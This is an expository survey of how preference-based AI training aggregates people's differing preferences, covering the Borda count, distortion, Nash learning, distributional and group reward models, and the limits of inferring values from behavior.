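There is a reasonable case for the Borda count. When people always choose the answer they like better, an answer's Borda count is the share of answers that each person ranks below it, averaged over the population. Everyone therefore has the same influence, and we don't have to compare one person's utility with another's. The rule also tends to favor widely acceptable answers. In the first example, 40% of people get nothing from the joke, while 90% prefer the explanation to the link.

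Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. This condition probably fails when some answers are much more controversial than others. In their example, most users of a chatbot for college applicants come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poor students. Counting wins trains the chatbot to leave out this information, although a minority badly needs it. They also point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous if a few people feel strongly about something harmful.

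Pairwise data also limit which voting rules one can compute. A *scoring rule* gives a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only scoring rule one can compute from pairwise shares. For example, pairwise shares don't determine how many first places each answer has. Suppose one voter ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and A and C each have one first place. If the voters instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B and C have the first places. One can also compute the Copeland rule from pairwise shares, but it is not a scoring rule. It ranks answers by how many others they beat by a majority, and the joke would win under it.

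The data don't force developers to use the Borda count, and few deliberately chose it. It results from a formula that statisticians designed to estimate a single set of scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not anyone intended it. Shirali and colleagues, who favor the average reward, agree that how to combine people's interests is a social and political question. The result of training also depends on which answers a developer happened to generate for comparison, whereas an election has a known list of candidates.

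People who know the rule also have a reason to lie. If more than a sixth of those who love the joke claimed to prefer the link over the explanation, the explanation would win less than 60% of its comparisons, and the joke would come first.

### How much average utility can be lost

If the goal is to maximize average utility, a method's *distortion* measures how far it can fall short. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the method's average utility, in the worst-case population. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses answer x over answer y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). With β = 5, a person chooses an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 more than 99% of the time.

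Even with unlimited data, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β = 5. To see why, suppose 19.9% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. All comparisons then split evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.199 and the others 0.080, but the labels contain no clue as to which answer is special. With many answers to choose from, a method will almost certainly pick an ordinary one.

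Gölz and colleagues prove that for large β the Borda count's distortion is at least about β, twice this limit. They also prove an upper bound, the square of the expression above, which is 6.4 when β = 5. These results also apply to leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, so the top chatbot may be much less useful on average than one below it. The ranking also depends on which chatbots users compare most often.

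Losses can be much larger because developers usually keep a trained chatbot close to the original model by limiting the KL divergence between them. Suppose β = 10 and nearly everyone values answer A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. C almost always beats both A and B, but B loses slightly less often because a few people prefer it. B therefore scores higher than A if nearly all comparisons involve C. If the original model hardly ever gives C, training can only shift a chatbot kept close to it between A and B, so it will end up giving B, whose average utility is 500 times lower. In general, the worst-case loss grows exponentially with β. This example is extreme, since C must appear in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as A or B.

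Gölz and colleagues find that a different method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without a limit on the KL divergence. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time, instead of fitting scores. In the first example, it would always tell the joke. But its guarantee is about the worst case, so it doesn't give a better result in every case. Medium summaries narrowly beat both short and long ones, so Nash learning would also choose them, even though their average reward is a quarter below the best.

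### Learning how much people disagree

Another approach is to give each answer a range of possible utilities. In *distributional preference learning*, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to output an average μ and a spread s for each answer, so that

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a second version, the model gives a probability for each of ten levels of utility.

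They tested both versions on chatbot answers, with half of the labels based on which answer was more helpful and half on which was less harmful. The training data didn't indicate which criterion was used for each label. In the first version, the answers themselves accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in utility when models were trained on only one criterion, but 53% when they were trained on the mixed data. This drop suggests that something hidden was affecting the labels.

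Siththaranjan and colleagues then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The version with ten levels did so 32% of the time when they compared answers by average score, but only 13% when they compared them by the bottom 1% of each answer's range. With this second method, it recognized helpful answers with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The method works because harmful answers often score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. It would also penalize an answer that most people love and a few hate, which is not always desirable.

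Comparisons alone provide limited information about these ranges. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, and an even split could reflect either strong disagreement or indifference. The method also treats the utilities of two answers as independent, although the same person judges both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two labels, called anchors, to the comparisons. In simulations, this improved estimates of both the average and the spread.

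Shirali and colleagues instead use pairs of comparisons that the same person made. They improve *direct preference optimization*, a popular method that trains a chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model, and which also ranks answers by Borda count. If m is the average difference in reward between two answers and V is its variance across people, then the share of people who choose the better-rewarded answer is approximately

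σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The usual method ignores the second term. Paired labels make it possible to estimate V, because they show how far one choice predicts another by the same person. In a simulation with three groups and 40 possible answers, the usual method favored a compromise, while the corrected one favored the answers with the highest average reward. The formula is an approximation, and it becomes less accurate as people's rewards differ more.

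### Following the majority on each pair

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that standard training gives people with strong preferences too little weight. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of people's own weights in which the more predictable a person's choices are, the less that person counts. Someone whose preferences are ten times as strong as another person's has only about twice as much influence. (The paper says that the influence of people with extremely strong preferences falls to zero, but its formula implies that it levels off.)

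Their remedy, the *sign estimator*, picks scores whose ranking agrees with as many labels as possible, however far apart the scores are. It would rank the joke above the explanation and the explanation above the link. This ranking agrees with 70% of the labels, compared with 63% for the Borda ranking.

The sign estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if people's tastes are symmetric around the average, meaning that each deviation is as common as its opposite. The majority then prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. This assumption covers the bell-shaped distributions of tastes that economists often use, but it excludes cases where a majority has a weak preference and a minority has a strong opposing one. In Aouad and colleagues' opening example, 70% of people slightly prefer one of two options and 30% strongly prefer the other. The sign estimator would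 make the same mistake there as standard training, because it also follows the majority.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, created by giving a language model real people's survey answers, whose tastes were not exactly symmetric. With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 degrees under standard training to 41, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about 12% to 8%. It also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five types. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback. However, the error is only guaranteed to shrink with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it may require eight times as much data. Finding the exact solution can also be impractical, so the experiments used an approximation.

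### Separate rewards for separate groups

If developers know each annotator's type, they don't need symmetry. One option, explained in the previous section, is to have every type label each pair and keep only the unanimous labels. In the summary example, this would discard 91% of the labels comparing short with medium summaries.

With more than three types, no direct training method of the kind Shirali and colleagues study can avoid this loss and still be sure of finding the best chatbot for the average reward as the data grow. They kept only unanimous labels when training a language model for three simulated types who preferred different response lengths. Agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct training, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. But they drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so these gains don't account for the harm of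 training on less data.

The other option, averaging a separate reward model for each type, uses all the labels but takes more resources. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a version that needs fewer, in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions. Developers then have to learn only a few weights per person, but they still need to know which labels came from whom.

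Learning methods can also give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. The authors used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured each group's distortion. This is how well the group would do with its best single mixture of coffees, divided by how well it actually did. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 when the mixture could depend on a person's groups. Serving all four coffees equally often gave 1.12, so the worst-served group would have been better off with no learning than with one learned mixture for everyone. Using the groups helped because membership predicted taste. The paper proves that when membership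 contains no information about preferences, no method can guarantee lower distortion than ordinary Nash learning.

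## Inferring human values from population data

Annotators know which question they are answering, whereas most records of behavior come from people booking trains, scrolling through videos and writing posts for their own reasons. These records cover far more people than any set of labels, but researchers who look for values in them must first decide what counts as a value and how it would show in behavior.

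### Sorting travelers into groups

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a society as a few groups with different priorities instead of as one average. In the model, everyone shares a *grounding*, which scores every option on every value, such as how comfortable a train route is. Each group also has a *value system*, a set of weights that add up to one and are applied to these scores. The weighted sum of the scores is the group's utility in a Bradley-Terry model.

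The researchers applied the model to a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine hypothetical choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of comparisons where this definition did not rank the routes, the computer could treat either one as more comfortable.

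The algorithm assigns each traveler to the group whose weights match the most of their choices, then adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit the new groups, and repeats. It also favors groups that differ clearly from each other, and it sometimes adds or removes a group at random to escape from a poor solution. A single set of weights matched 80.7% of the average traveler's choices, and three groups matched 84.5%:

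| Group | Travelers | Largest weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | comfort 92% | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | time 70%, comfort 26% | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | cost 89% | 81.6% |

Business travelers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the sample. The algorithm wasn't given the purpose of anyone's trip, so this pattern suggests that the groups reflect a real difference between travelers, though it may not be a difference in values. If an employer pays for the ticket, even a thrifty person will choose the faster train, and the same person may look for the cheapest train on a shopping trip.

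The weights also depend on the units of the scores. If every comfort score were ten times as large, the comfort group's reported weights of 92% on comfort, 5% on cost and 2% on time would become 57%, 31% and 12%, and all routes would rank exactly as before. Comparisons between groups are safer because the groups share the same scores. On any scale, the comfort group cares more about comfort relative to cost than the cost group does.

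The number of groups was partly a matter of judgment. Two groups scored best on the researchers' own measure of quality, but they chose three because two fitted the choices hardly better than one. A more serious problem is that a single reward function for everyone, trained without requiring it to respect the three values, matched about 96% of the choices. The data therefore don't establish that travelers have different values. That conclusion requires assuming that people's choices are weighted sums of the values on the researchers' list.

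Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people in a multicultural society may not agree on what a value means. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, found such disagreement when they asked 1,079 people which of 19 basic values they saw in 5,211 social media posts. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for other people and had nothing to do with tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Overall, agreement between raters was low. A language model adjusted to a few of a person's own ratings predicted that person's other ratings better than the consensus of other raters did. Anyone who infers a population's values from its posts therefore has to choose whose reading of the posts to use. Because posts are public, they may also involve preference falsification.

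In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the clustering method to sequences of actions and test it on simulated societies. They still assume that people nearly agree on what each value means, and give medicine as an example of a field where this is realistic.

### Watching more than one wants to

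Online platforms usually rank content by how people react to it, assuming that people spend time on what they like. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest who ate them was hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, a person watches one item after another. After each item, there is a probability q that the person, on reflection, still wants more. Once they have had enough, an impulse keeps them watching for another item with probability p. An item is worth v to them while they still want more and nothing afterwards, and watching it always costs W, the value of the time. On average,

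session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The term 1/(1 − q) is the number of items the person wants, and p/(1 − p) is the number they watch after they have had enough. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1:

| Feed | Items wanted | Items watched on impulse | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More interesting | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
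| Harder to stop | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Hardest to stop | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

If sessions grow from five items to eight, the platform can't tell from the average whether its users gained 6 or lost 3. In this model, the full distribution of session lengths would distinguish these two feeds, but it wouldn't distinguish all feeds. Swapping p and q leaves the distribution unchanged, so a feed with five wanted items and three impulsive ones has the same distribution as a feed with four of each, even though the benefit is 7 in the first and 4 in the second. The value of an item, v, doesn't affect session length as long as people keep coming.

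People stay away if they expect a visit to do them more harm than good. If a platform keeps making its feed harder to stop watching, sessions will therefore grow longer until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only this, the longest sessions leave users with no net benefit. They also show that maximizing session length comes close to maximizing users' benefit when hardly any content is hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. Slow content can also make session length a poor guide to users' benefit, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short one.

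To find out which kind of feed it has, a platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they actually stayed. It could also interrupt the feed with short breaks. If many people leave at these breaks, impulse was probably keeping them there.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a person's considered judgment as what the person really wants. Most people would agree in the case of potato chips, but viewing records don't support this assumption any more than the opposite one, that the impulse is the true preference and the later regret is a mistake.

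### Preferences and ways of deciding

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is general. One can set out their argument as follows:

1. A person's behavior results from their preferences together with a *planner*, which is their way of turning preferences into actions, including all their biases.
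2. For any behavior and any preferences, there is a planner that leads from the preferences to the behavior.
3. Even complete knowledge of a person's behavior therefore rules out no preferences.
4. The simplest combinations of preferences and planner that fit the behavior include absurd ones, and every sensible combination has an opposite that is about equally simple.
5. So neither observation nor a rule of choosing the simplest explanation can identify what the person wants.

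The second premise is easy to prove, because a planner can ignore preferences and always produce the observed behavior. "Complete knowledge" here includes what the person would do in every possible situation. Watching Anna after her café has moved can help only an observer who knows how she makes decisions.

The fourth premise is the surprising one, since scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Three absurd explanations fit Anna's behavior. She may want nothing and just act as she does. She may value each action only because she takes it. Or she may hate every action she takes and always choose what she likes least. The program for each explanation needs only a description of her behavior and a few extra lines. No explanation can be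 much shorter, because any program that correctly explains her behavior can also generate it.

A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to specify each of Anna's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. This also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

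However, the conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. If Anna wants coffee and is fairly good at getting what she wants, a program that describes her as hating coffee and being equally good at getting what she hates is almost as short as one that describes her correctly. Simplicity therefore gives no good reason to prefer either description.

Opposite preferences can lead to the same action, as in a poker hand where Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice may stay in the hand because she wants the money and trusts the odds that she will win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards.

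### What an observer has to add

People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose assuming *resource rationality*, an idea from psychology that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This assumption makes it implausible that someone reliably pursues what they hate, and it gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea and doubted it, because they thought that it would be extremely hard to carry out and that explaining biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems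 wrongly equates human goals with those of evolution. The proposal by Tan and colleagues doesn't depend on equating the two. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either, but supplies the kind of assumption that the theorem shows to be necessary.

One could also ask people what they want. Answering is behavior too, and a person who always worked against their own preferences would presumably misreport them, so we have to assume that people usually know what they want and say so. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values. Still, this assumption is much weaker than assuming that people always do what they want, because it allows for someone who spends an evening watching videos and then says they regret it.

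Experiments can separate motives once we assume that choices roughly follow preferences. Suppose Anna can give herself and Ben $3 each, or take $5 and leave him $1. If she picks the equal split, she may be generous or she may dislike inequality. A second choice, between $3 each and $3 for her with $5 for Ben, can separate these motives, because generosity favors giving Ben $5 and a dislike of inequality favors the equal split. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used randomly drawn payoffs to cover all 625 such choices with amounts from 1 to 5. They found that most people put positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own. Participants also predicted each other's choices, which helped separate what they wanted from what they believed about others. Such experiments don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which already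 assumes the observer knows what people would do in every experiment.

### Whose preferences, or which norms?

Researchers who accept such assumptions still disagree about what an AI system should learn. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled labels serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the trained model will be direct with everyone. Gârbacea proposes that models learn each user's preferences within safety limits that apply to all, and cites a benchmark on which personalized models did 15 to 30% better than other models.

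This is persuasive for the length or style of an answer, because Anna's answer doesn't have to suit Ben. But a system that learns Anna's preferences from her viewing time may only learn which videos she finds hardest to stop watching. And some decisions can't be made separately for each person. A railway has one timetable, and to choose it well, the operator needs to know how many passengers would pay more for a faster train, but not which ones.

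For such shared rules, data on groups can be enough. But the data don't determine how much each group should count. When developers train a single reward model, the Borda count determines the weighting. Some rules also shouldn't depend on how many people like them. Tan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write out copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but there is a case for letting the copyright holders veto it.

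Tan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for systems that assist people over long periods or serve many people at once. People form preferences from reasons and values, which sometimes don't lead to a preference. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. Preferences also depend on social norms, some of which are oppressive, and preferences can change, sometimes because of the system itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the goal of satisfying expressed preferences doesn't, on its own, distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want.

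Tan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people affected should agree on those standards. They point out that annotators already do something like this when they judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than reporting what they would personally enjoy.

Tan and colleagues' argument shows that satisfying preferences isn't enough, but developers still face the problem of inference. They can only learn what people would agree to from what people say and do, so concealment, conformity and pooled disagreement can mislead them about norms as well. Tan and colleagues also accept that an assistant has to learn what its user prefers. For example, Anna's tastes should decide which route a travel app suggests to her, but they can't settle whether the app may exploit her weaknesses to sell her a more expensive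 ticket.

### Choosing when several explanations fit

A platform or a government may have to act before anyone has resolved such ambiguities. Suppose a trial of a new feed increases the average session from five items to eight. Users may want all eight items, or they may want only five and watch the other three on impulse. Both value profiles fit the data. The platform can keep the old feed, adopt the new one, or first run a survey that reveals the correct profile but costs 1 per user. Using the benefits calculated above, and defining *regret* as the difference from the best choice under the same profile, we get:

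| Choice | Users want eight | Users want five | Lowest benefit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old feed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Adopt the new feed | 16 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Run the survey, then choose | 15 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The *maximin* rule chooses the option with the highest guaranteed benefit, which is the old feed. Under this rule, the platform would reject even a very cheap survey, because paying for it lowers the guaranteed benefit. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Without the survey, the platform would adopt the new feed, since wrongly rejecting it leads to a regret of 6 and wrongly adopting it leads to a regret of 3. With the survey available, the platform would run it, as it would at any cost below 3. If the platform were willing to assign a probability to each profile, it could maximize the expected benefit instead.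 Without a survey, it would then adopt the new feed if the probability that users want all eight items is above one third.

The survey only has to show whether users want more than six of the new feed's eight items, because the new feed is better whenever they do.

Both rules require measuring benefits on the same scale under every profile. They also help little when the identified set is very large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if no preferences can be ruled out, every policy risks at least half the largest regret that any policy could cause.

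The ambiguity doesn't matter when all the profiles that fit the data favor the same choice. Suppose the platform learns that each item in the new feed is worth 4 to users, rather than 3, until they have seen as many as they want. The new feed then gives a benefit of 24 if they want eight items and 12 if they want five, while the old feed gives 10 in either case. The platform should adopt the new feed without a survey, although it still doesn't know how much of it people want to watch. Similarly, a railway doesn't need to know how its passengers weigh speed, price and comfort if a new route is better than the old one on all three. But the profiles can agree only if we have already ruled out those in which people pursue the opposite of what they want. If those profiles remain in the identified set, any policy that is better under one profile is worse under its opposite.
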